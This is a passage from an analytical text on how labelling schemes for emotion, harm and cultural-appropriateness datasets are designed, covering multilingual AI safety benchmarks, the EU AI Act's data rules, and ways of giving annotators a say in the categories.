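It is unknown whether the choice of annotators harmed the model. Its average score was 0.46 out of 1, with 0.86 for gratitude and 0 for grief. But the test labels came from the same annotators, so if they shared a misreading of American slang, the model would have been marked correct for repeating it. The score for grief can be explained by its rarity in the data, where admiration was 30 times more common. Demszky and colleagues list the annotators' shared background as a possible source of bias. They could test for this by having the writers of the comments, or regular readers of the same forums, label a sample.

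### Six emotions in 28 languages

Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, dealt with the mismatch between writers and annotators by recruiting fluent speakers of 28 languages, mostly from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. The speakers labelled nearly 100,000 texts; they could choose several emotions for each text and rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 3. But the categories were still Ekman's six emotions, plus "neutral".

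Annotators were meant to use "neutral" for texts without emotion, but the finished category contains every text that fits none of the six emotions. Someone who used it to measure how unemotional Yoruba news is could count reports full of pride or shame as unemotional. The list of emotions also varies slightly between languages, because the team left out disgust in English and surprise in Afrikaans after finding too few examples.

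The number of annotators per text creates a less obvious problem. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average intensity is above 0.5. If 40% of readers in every language would see weak fear, with an intensity of 1, in a certain kind of text, the chance that the text is labelled "fear" would still depend on how many people annotated it.

| Annotators per text | Example of a language | Chance of the label "fear" |
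|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tatar | 16% |
| 3 | Swahili | 35% |
| 5 | Chinese | 32% |
| 7 | German | 29% |

In this example the readers do not differ, yet Swahili texts get the label more than twice as often as Tatar ones. A researcher comparing the finished labels might mistake that for a cultural difference. Muhammad and colleagues published the individual annotations, so others can apply a different rule.

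Direct comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. For *CULEMO* (2025), at least five annotators in each of six countries gave emotion labels to 400 events. The majority labels from Germany and India matched for only 29% of the events. The best-matching pairs were the United Arab Emirates with Ethiopia and with Germany, both at 55%. People in two countries may really feel differently about the same event, in which case different labels are correct, so these mismatches do not prove that the labels lack invariance. Majorities of five also vary by chance. Annotators in the best-matching pairs often chose "neutral", which produces matches without any shared view of joy or fear.

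The datasets have little in common, as their treatment of one emotion shows. Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, which is about something a person did, from shame, which is about how the person appears to others or to themselves.

| Scheme | Where shame goes |
|---|---|
| ISEAR | Its own category, separate from guilt |
| *CULEMO* | Guilt |
| Demszky and colleagues, 27 emotions | Embarrassment |
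| Demszky and colleagues, reduced to Ekman's six | Sadness |
| Muhammad and colleagues | No category, so one of the six or "neutral" |

Even if annotators agreed perfectly within each project, a researcher who merged the data still could not study shame. This seriously weakens content validity for any society where people talk about shame more than guilt.

### Ten incompatible lists of harm

Safety datasets contain harmful texts or requests, and developers use them to teach a model what to refuse or to test whether it refuses. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 such datasets. They found at least ten schemes for classifying harm, and the categories in one did not map simply onto those in another. Some schemes divided texts into hateful, abusive and neutral, another classified them only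 as offensive or not, and others had eight kinds of toxicity, ten forbidden behaviours or twelve hazards. The dominant schemes began in English, and the translated datasets kept them unchanged.

The auditors compared coverage across six harms: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. French and Swahili each had material originally written in that language for four of the six, and Hausa for two. Neither African language had any such material on self-harm or sexual content. People often speak of both indirectly, so a dataset translated from English will probably miss the local euphemisms. Swahili had original material on political misinformation, collected around an election, while French had none, so a lack of resources does not explain every gap.

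These counts depend on the auditors' own six categories. One researcher wrote Hausa prompts about violence against individuals, which fits none of the six, so the prompts added nothing to Hausa's total. Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is a smaller version of the caste problem.

Translation can also change what a text means, so the label attached to the English original may no longer fit. One team used the same process to translate texts into Hausa and Swahili, and set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili policy documents scored 93 and the Hausa ones 66, but the team released both.

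In one dataset, Kenyan fact-checkers labelled passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.13. Onuoha and colleagues infer that the categories did not match distinctions the fact-checkers shared. This is plausible, but the low agreement could also arise because degrees of severity are hard to separate in any country. The *AfriHate* labels, which African researchers designed, produced agreement of 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili, so the same scheme can work much better in one language than in another.

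Better evidence may already exist, because researchers have labelled the same pool of Swahili tweets under different schemes for four datasets. The auditors point out that comparing the labels tweet by tweet would show how much a judgement of harm depends on the scheme and how much on the text.

### Where to put local harms

In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as attending someone's funeral, so a chatbot makes an embarrassing mistake if it is shown a picture of a clock, asked "Should I gift this?" and recommends it as a present. The object and the question are both harmless, and no ordinary hazard list covers this kind of mistake. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,448 such prompts, each with a picture, from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Annotators judged each answer once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness,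 using separate categories for each.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combines several safety datasets into 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. It uses the existing hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium, so that others can compare results. Azime and colleagues wrote a new list instead.

| Project | Categories | Treatment of local harms |
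|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Eight safety hazards and eight kinds of cultural violation | A separate judgement |
| Azime and colleagues | Ten, from English-language lists, company policies and African policy papers | Part of the single list |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Eleven of the twelve MLCommons hazards | Nearest hazard, or "Others" |

Parrish and colleagues made unusually productive use of a residual category, "Other", to find the causes of cultural offence. They began with two broad causes, religious insensitivity and disregard for customs, and had a language model sort the annotators' written explanations into them. Whenever a theme kept appearing in "Other", they made it a category, and they repeated this until fewer than 50 explanations were left. One of the new categories, group discrimination, mentions caste. The language model may have missed some themes, but a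 requester who discarded the explanations in "Other" would have found none of the new categories.

The annotators were less varied than the prompts. Agreement in Singapore was above 0.9, but the annotators there worked in Malay and Tamil groups. There was no Chinese group, although about three quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese and the clock taboo is a Chinese one. In Korea, agreement was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. A vendor's annotators judged the English prompts and members of the research team judged the Korean ones, so the difference could be due to either the language or the annotators.

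Abdelnasser and colleagues kept the standard list, so they had to force some material into it. They put one source's prompts about "politically sensitive topics" under "defamation" because they inspected the prompts and decided they fitted there. That may be true of those prompts, but the two categories are different. The MLCommons definition of defamation requires a verifiably false claim that could injure a living person's reputation, so true criticism of a minister can be politically sensitive without being defamatory. In another source, ten of the fourteen categories had no equivalent and went to "Others", which the team leaves out when it averages results across hazards. The team also dropped specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, because automated checkers could not judge it reliably.

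### What happened to the models

Azime and colleagues asked AI models to sort prompts into their ten categories. The best model scored about 59 out of 100, and the categories models most often got wrong included "systemic risks" and "ethical and moral risk". The team takes this as support for consulting Africans about safety categories. But models also scored low on English translations of the same prompts. One model adapted to African languages scored 58 in English and 55 in the original languages. Vague boundaries between categories probably explain more of the failure than unfamiliar cultures do. A deceptive election campaign, for example, could count as an ethical risk or as political manipulation, but each prompt had only one correct category.

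The same project does provide direct evidence that models treat users differently. An AI judge rated how safely models answered the prompts, from 0 to 100.

| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The gap is small for the strongest model and very large for the weakest. The models' poor command of the languages explains at least some of it. Many answers to harmful requests were unhelpful only because they were too garbled to use. A test that counted unhelpful answers as refusals would rate such a model as safe in Wolof when it had only failed to write the language, so the label "refused" would lack construct validity.

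Training a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on prompts and suitable answers from the AfriGuard data raised its score for distinguishing safe and unsafe prompts in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. A version also trained on the safety labels and the ten categories scored 86.4, so the local examples helped, but the local categories added nothing measurable on this task. Results for a second model were mixed.

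Parrish and colleagues' results are the clearest sign that a general hazard list misses real failures. They tested three models in 14 combinations of country and language, and in all 42 cases the rate of culturally inappropriate answers was higher than the rate of unsafe ones. For English prompts from Pakistan, one model gave no unsafe answers, but 41% of its answers were culturally inappropriate.

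The size of the problem is much less certain. The 41% appears to be 7 answers out of 17. The team wrote its prompts to provoke cultural mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. An automated judge produced the scores, and it missed roughly two thirds of the violations that people found in models that seldom broke the rules. The models' language ability also matters. In five of the six countries, between 18% and 29% of the answers in local languages were badly ungrammatical, compared with under 2% of the answers in English. In Taiwan, the figure for answers in Chinese was under 1%.

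Abdelnasser and colleagues compared answers to the same requests in different varieties of Arabic. The share of answers that were unsafe or doubtful, averaged over the hazards, rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to 25.4% in the regional varieties for a model called Karnak, and from 11.4% to 12.9% for Fanar. A third model, ALLaM, showed no clear change. These measured effects of dialect on safety depend on the automated checker. Two other checkers, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, both use the MLCommons hazards, but Llama Guard 4 classed 8.8% of Karnak's answers as unsafe and PolyGuard 0.8%. When people checked a sample, they found that PolyGuard had caught only 6.7% of the unsafe answers. A shared list of hazards is evidently not enough to make two sets of labels comparable.

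The harm in the audit of Hausa, Swahili and French is inferred. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation succeeded between 42% and 71% of the time in languages with little data. They argue that this result fits the lack of native safety data in such languages, and it would also fit models being generally weaker in them. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train one copy of a model with native Hausa examples of self-harm and another with the same number of translated examples, then test both on requests from Hausa speakers.

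### The case for shared schemes

Researchers could measure the difference between standard and Lebanese Arabic only because they used the same list of harms for both. If a model fails 10% of a French test covering twelve hazards and 15% of a Hausa test covering only offensiveness, we can't tell from those figures which users get the worse product. Speakers of smaller languages have the most to lose from separate schemes, because a comparison on equal terms is their best argument when they ask a company to do better. They also have the least data, and a shared scheme lets researchers pool it.

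Shared schemes can also protect people whose neighbours disapprove of them. In the project by Parrish and colleagues, an answer is appropriate if it fits the country's "cultural and religious values and social norms". An answer can violate this standard by imposing a foreign moral framework, for instance by being individualistic in a collectivist setting or neglecting duties to parents. Suppose a young woman asks whether she has to marry the man her parents have chosen, and the chatbot answers that she may refuse. Most annotators in her country might mark this as inappropriate, even though she belongs to the same culture and the answer may be what she needs.

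The Hindi and Tamil annotators in India were all Hindus, so any judgement they made about respect for Muslims came from members of the religious majority. Where many people consider contempt for a minority normal, a rule written elsewhere that counts such contempt as hate may be the only protection the minority has in the data. The measured differences between countries in ratings of offensiveness are no reason to drop such a rule, because a majority's ratings can be sincere and consistent but still unfair.

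Judging safety and appropriateness separately reduces the conflict. If annotators label the answer to the young woman both "safe" and "inappropriate", a developer can see the clash, which a single combined label would hide, and decide that her freedom matters more than her neighbours' approval.

The weakness of the argument is that a shared scheme protects only the groups its designers thought of. A universal definition of hate that omits caste does not protect Dalits from attacks based on caste. This is a reason to add to the shared scheme rather than replace it, so that annotators in India could record attacks based on caste but would still have to record those based on religion.

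Adding local categories need not make datasets less comparable if each one belongs under exactly one shared category. Demszky and colleagues could group their 27 emotions into Ekman's six or into four broad sentiments, but if they had recorded only sadness, nobody could tell from the labels which texts expressed remorse. Similarly, a requester who records "attack by caste" as a kind of hate speech can report figures for caste attacks alone or for all hate speech. Finer categories take annotators longer, and someone has to decide where each belongs, which can lead to mistakes such as filing political sensitivity under defamation. Even with shared categories, labels from different countries can't be assumed comparable until annotators in those countries have labelled some of the same items and people from the groups concerned have checked the results.

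## Giving annotators a say in the categories

Adding caste to a labelling scheme's list of protected groups is easy, but usually only the requester has the authority to do it. Proposals for changing this differ in how much of that authority they would transfer. Under the mildest, requesters would disclose how they chose their categories. Some researchers also record what annotators bring to their judgements, but keep the categories fixed. A few projects have let annotators, or the people the data describe, write part of the scheme.

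### Documenting who decided

After their fieldwork in Sofia and Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues proposed that a dataset's documentation should state whose product the labels serve, whose rationale lies behind the categories, who settled disagreements, and who decided whether the labels were correct. Clients would also record their instructions and the procedure for doubtful cases.

For the face-labelling job in Sofia, the answers would fit on one page. The labels served a face recognition model for mobile phones, the client wrote the list of seven ethnicities and made the final decision on doubtful faces, and the founder of the labelling firm did the final quality check. The page would not have added a category for Arab faces, but a phone maker considering the model could have seen from it that only the client had any say in the list, and asked for a test on the missing groups.

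Miceli and colleagues expect resistance to documentation because it takes time and companies may treat some details as trade secrets. The company that ordered the car damage labels asked them not to publish the labels, which it considered a strategic advantage. They argue that documentation would help companies trace mistakes, comply with data protection law and keep knowledge that otherwise leaves with experienced staff. But a company could get most of these benefits while keeping the documentation private, so outsiders will probably see it only if a law or an important customer requires it.

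Miceli, Yang and colleagues point out in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* that many discretionary decisions about training images in industrial computer vision go unrecorded. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a further project, turns from describing finished datasets to describing how people produce them. The researchers worked for two and a half years with staff at labelling companies in Bulgaria and Argentina, holding 33 interviews and five design workshops and developing prototypes for documenting the process. Annotators are well placed to help with this documentation because they know which instructions caused trouble.

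Annotators can help describe a dataset without helping to decide what goes into it. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. It credits the activities with encouraging reflection and useful criticism, but notes that participants receive fixed roles and very clear tasks because the main aim is a better dataset. An annotator in such a group could explain why a category fails but have no power to change it.

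*CrowdWorkSheets* offers requesters a form with 25 questions about the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis of the labels and the release of the dataset. Requesters state what they assumed about annotators, which perspectives they favoured or screened out, how individual answers became final labels, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. These questions would expose many of the problems in the projects described so far, but none is directly about who wrote the categories or whether annotators could change them.

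The paper illustrates the form with an invented project in which annotators rate the toxicity of 20,000 tweets. The requester takes the definition of toxicity and the four-point scale from earlier publications. It tests several versions of the instructions and picks the one that annotators report as least confusing. It also excludes anyone who doesn't mark as toxic several tweets that the research team considers unambiguously toxic. Annotators therefore influence the wording of the instructions, but the requester has already chosen the concept. The form shows this, so someone who objects to the definition can see who chose it.

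Researchers often leave out this kind of information. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers were in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with how computers handle human language.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
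|---|---|
| Recruitment of annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Release of the guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The guidelines matter most here, because they contain the definitions. Without them, a reader may learn that annotators found 4,000 hateful posts but not what counted as hate. Papers on subjects where definitions are most disputed, such as hate speech and bias, did not report more overall than other papers.

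The percentages are approximate. On 72 tasks that people had also checked, the model's answers matched the ones people had agreed on 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. But people agreed less about recruitment, expertise and the availability of guidelines, often because the papers were vague. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and these probably report more about annotation than other papers do.

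In 2022 the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist of responsible research practices for authors. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and kept improving afterwards, but more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist, and suggest that it may have formalized habits that were already spreading. It is hard to know what would have happened without the checklist, because there was no comparable group of conferences that did not have one.

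### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has turned part of this into law. Article 10 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, governs the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including labelling, and for formulating their assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. They must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

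Suppose a company trains a recruitment tool on application letters that annotators in Manila have labelled "professional" or "unprofessional", and sells it in Spain. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the company has to work out what "professional" is meant to measure and whether the labels suit Spanish applicants. It does not have to consult the annotators or the applicants, and it can keep the final decision about the category. The company must also document its labelling procedures for the authorities, but it does not have to publish that documentation.

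The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out a social network's hate speech filter, so Article 10 does not cover many of the labels that critics worry about most. The duty was originally due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

### Recording what annotators bring to a judgement

Outsiders can learn about the requester's decisions from disclosure, but little about what annotators thought. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried to fill that gap with "reflexive annotating", in which annotators explain how their background shaped each judgement. Thirty people recruited through the online platform Prolific first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They next rated the fairness of two advertisements,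 one for a secretary and one for a beauty product. They then marked the passages that had influenced them, attached the relevant parts of their identity to each, and wrote a short explanation.

One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair". When she went back over it, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people with perfect English. A dataset that kept only the rating would have recorded her first impression as her considered view. Other participants said there were things they could not judge well, such as the experience of disabled people or ethnic minorities. A requester could use this to decide who else should see an item.

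The method also reproduced the problem of fixed categories on a small scale. The same woman criticised the beauty advertisement mainly for excluding people on lower incomes, but tagged her comment "gender". Participants could add identities to the list to describe themselves, and one added "militantism (feminist)", but they all had to rate the text on the requester's fairness scale, with a definition of fairness supplied.

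The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, which comes to £4.80 per person, or £2.40 per text. That would be very expensive for a large dataset, although annotators on a longer job would do the introductory exercises only once. The task was also emotionally difficult for some participants. In follow-up interviews with five of them, one man described returning to painful childhood memories, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another participant was uneasy until she learned that Prolific would not share her data.

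Some people wrote very little, in one case just "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision not to put in more effort, but the participants may also have misunderstood the task or wanted to finish quickly. The researchers had no comparison group, so they cannot show how often reflection changes a label.

Munir and colleagues used a procedure called AXLE, the conversation before labelling that raised ratings of harm in their experiment. It begins with a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. The AI system then asks up to five questions, steering the conversation towards seven aspects of experience, including language, class and disability, without naming them. The conversation produces a written account of about 170 words, which the annotator reviews before labelling.

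AXLE changed the labels as well as the explanations.

| | Without AXLE | With AXLE |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Labels of "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Explanations based only on the literal wording | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Explanations that drew on the annotator's own position | 20.8% | 50.8% |

The last two rows come from 240 explanations by 24 people. They are less surprising, since annotators who have just told their story and can still see it on the screen are likely to mention it. The change in the labels is more important. It also occurred among annotators without direct experience of the subject, and the effect on harm ratings was, if anything, larger for them. Many of them drew on experiences the researchers had not recruited for. In the tasks about gender, for example, some heterosexual men reasoned from their class or the region where they grew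 up.

AXLE may have pushed people towards harsher ratings on some subjects but not others. For posts about gender, the average harm rating hardly changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the labels spread out, so people must have moved in opposite directions. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same. This could be because AXLE steered people towards harsher ratings, or because most of them noticed the same insult. There were too few posts on each subject to be sure of either pattern.

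The researchers acknowledge that a requester could use such a procedure to manufacture the labels they want. They could open with a story about a victim to find more harm, or with one about an unjust accusation to find less. The annotators would answer sincerely either way. Publishing the story and the questions would let others check whether a requester had done this.

AXLE costs little, adding about two Canadian dollars per person for ten posts. The median session lasted 51 minutes with it and 44 without, and participants earned 15 to 20 dollars an hour. A requester could reuse each participant's account for hundreds of similar posts, and a developer who models annotators separately could feed the accounts into the model. A less visible drawback is that several participants disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status in order to do a labelling job.

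Annotators chose from the same five degrees of harm with or without AXLE, so they could object to the scale itself only in the written explanation.

### Writing the scheme with annotators

Experience can also shape the questions. The Uli dataset of 2023 contains tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Experts who identified as women or as LGBTQIA people in South Asia labelled them for gendered abuse by answering three questions about each tweet. One was whether the tweet would be abuse if aimed at a person of a marginalised gender or sexuality, and another was whether it would be abuse if aimed at anyone else. A single "abusive" label would not record that difference. But choosing annotators for their experience does not determine who has the final say over the questions, and all of these annotators still had to answer the same three.

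Rizvi's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), describes a more direct attempt to involve annotators, in a project on language hostile to autistic people. By the fourth round of labelling, the annotators had placed sentences on a scale, compared sentences with one another, and answered a series of questions from which an algorithm calculated a score without showing them how. They then met for a design session, repeated the three exercises together and simplified the labels.

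These annotators wanted fewer categories, although critics of requesters' schemes often assume that annotators would ask for richer ones. Some annotators in Sofia and Buenos Aires also told Miceli and colleagues that their work was easier with a small number of classes. An annotator who has to choose between "slightly" and "moderately" hostile hundreds of times a day may know better than the requester that the distinction is guesswork. But what is easier for annotators can be worse for the people a scheme is meant to protect. If a simpler scheme no longer separates an insult from a call to withhold medical care, autistic people lose information that could matter to them.

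Simpler schemes also tend to raise agreement, because two people who would have chosen neighbouring labels may now choose the same one. To account for this, Rizvi reduced all the schemes to "ableist" and "not ableist" before comparing agreement. The researchers designed the exercises and the scoring algorithm, and presumably kept the final say over the dataset. But the annotators could rewrite the labels in front of the people responsible for them, which none of the platforms in Venezuela allowed.

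World Wide Dishes, a collection of text and images about food, gave outsiders influence before anyone had submitted data. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) say they built it because datasets gathered from the internet contain little about food in many regions and blur distinctions between the dishes they do include. One such dataset had a single "pottage" for eight African countries, though each makes its own version with different ingredients.

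The project had three overlapping groups. Contributors described dishes they knew, ambassadors recruited contributors in their home regions and passed on their concerns, and core organisers ran the project. In focus groups beforehand, community members said it mattered when people eat a dish and which utensils they use. The organisers, who would not have thought of either field themselves, added both to the form. By the end of April 2024 the collection had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

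The organisers also avoided some decisions that a conventional scheme would have forced, such as which country a dish belonged to or which recipe was authentic, and 101 dishes have more than one region. Contributors could type in a region or an ethnic group when the list of countries was too coarse. This freedom was fairly easy to give, since no one loses anything when a field for utensils is added. But when a scheme allows only one label per item, adding "attack by caste" may mean taking posts out of another category, and people who cared about that category could object.

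Contributors changed the procedure as well. The organisers had planned to communicate by mailing list and social media, but community members asked for WhatsApp groups and got them. Ambassadors pointed out that the university's consent form was hard to understand even in translation, so the team wrote a short version.

The core organisers still made the final decisions, consulting ambassadors when they thought it necessary. They chose which changes to make to the form, removed duplicates, standardised the names of regions and languages, and deleted images without a clear licence. They deleted those images because they had decided to publish the dataset openly, and Hall and colleagues regret that the deletions erased valuable cultural knowledge. Contributors who cared more about recording a dish than about licensing could not overrule the organisers.

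The project also took a year, and the researchers call the process very hard to scale. They had no money to pay contributors, and some ambassadors were reluctant to ask friends and relatives to work for free. The organisers, who were also ambassadors, wrote the account, and they report contributors' experiences mostly at second hand. The account is good evidence of which suggestions they accepted, but weaker evidence of how many they missed.

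### Who speaks for a community

Ambassadors know their communities better than a distant requester does, but they also choose whom to ask. One Nigerian ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three largest ethnic groups, were under-represented, and found a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word. This relied on a personal connection, as the original recruitment had, so a group would have been left out if no ambassador knew anyone in it or noticed its absence.

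The project's leaderboard shows how few people can represent a country. Nigeria has 103 dishes from 22 contributors, but Algeria has 85 from four and the Philippines has 33 from one. A developer who used the Filipino entries to test a model's knowledge of Filipino food would be testing the model against one person's knowledge. That matters little for recipes, but it would matter a great deal if one person had decided which remarks about Filipinos count as hateful.

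Representatives can also have interests of their own. Suppose a company asks a religious organisation to help define disrespect towards its faith. The organisation may rightly identify insults that outsiders miss, but it may also count criticism of its leaders as disrespect. People who have left the faith are also affected, but probably have no organisation to speak for them. A requester can reduce this risk by consulting groups that disagree with one another and publishing how many people from each group took part. The requester still has to decide between these groups, so it cannot give up all its power over the categories.

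There is a reasonable argument for leaving the final decision with the requester. The requester answers to users and courts for what the product does, while an annotator who votes for a category will usually have moved on to another job. The requester also cannot simply drop a legally required category because annotators vote against it. But it can still have a duty to explain its decisions. It could let annotators propose changes, then reply to each proposal in writing and publish the ones it rejects. Gonzalo's objection to the hate speech examples would then have received an answer.

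### Exposure, comparison and pay

Documentation can put annotators at risk. *CrowdWorkSheets* warns that published details about them could make them identifiable, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues advise against collecting sensitive information when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

A few demographic details could be enough to identify an annotator. Of the 104 participants in the AXLE experiment, 49 had migrated to the country where they lived, and the whole group came from 23 countries of birth, or roughly two migrants per country. If a team with a similar group published each person's country of birth, sex and age band alongside their labels, many of the migrants would be the only person with their combination, while most people born in the United States or Canada would share theirs with many others. The people with the most to fear from exposure would therefore be the easiest to identify.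 Munir and colleagues remove platform IDs and check the personal accounts for identifying details before release. A requester can also publish group totals and restrict access to individual records, though this makes independent checks harder.

The four questions from Miceli and colleagues carry a similar risk. A company could answer "who settled disagreements?" by naming a minimum-wage reviewer, who would then take the blame for a category the client wrote. Recording roles instead of names would avoid this. Annotators who could lose their accounts for complaining also need a way to comment that the platform cannot trace to them.

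Open answers raise a different problem, because someone has to sort them before they can be counted or compared. If one annotator writes that a post "shames her family" and another that it "attacks her honour", a researcher must decide whether the two mean the same thing. Arzberger and colleagues grouped their participants' reflections into themes themselves, and two coders classified the AXLE explanations using a codebook. Both teams were open about this, and it was a reasonable way to analyse the material, but it moves the classification to a stage where the annotators are no longer present. Showing them the themes and asking what is missing would be an easy safeguard.

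Letting annotators write categories may also achieve little if their pay depends on the result. In the petrol station project, annotators who could invent their own categories tried to guess what the client wanted, because their firm was competing for a contract. The contributors to World Wide Dishes had no client to please, which may be one reason they spoke up so readily, but they were also unpaid. A requester that wants honest proposals from people who need the money should pay a fixed fee for the design session, whatever the annotators suggest.

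Giving annotators a say need not be expensive. If 20 annotators, paid $15 an hour, spend two hours discussing a draft scheme before labelling begins, the session costs $600. Having five people label each of 10,000 posts, at the same wage and 30 seconds a label, costs $6,250, so the discussion adds about a tenth to the labelling cost. The requester would have to tell the annotators what the labels are for, which Ali never learned when labelling damaged cars, and be willing to change the scheme afterwards.
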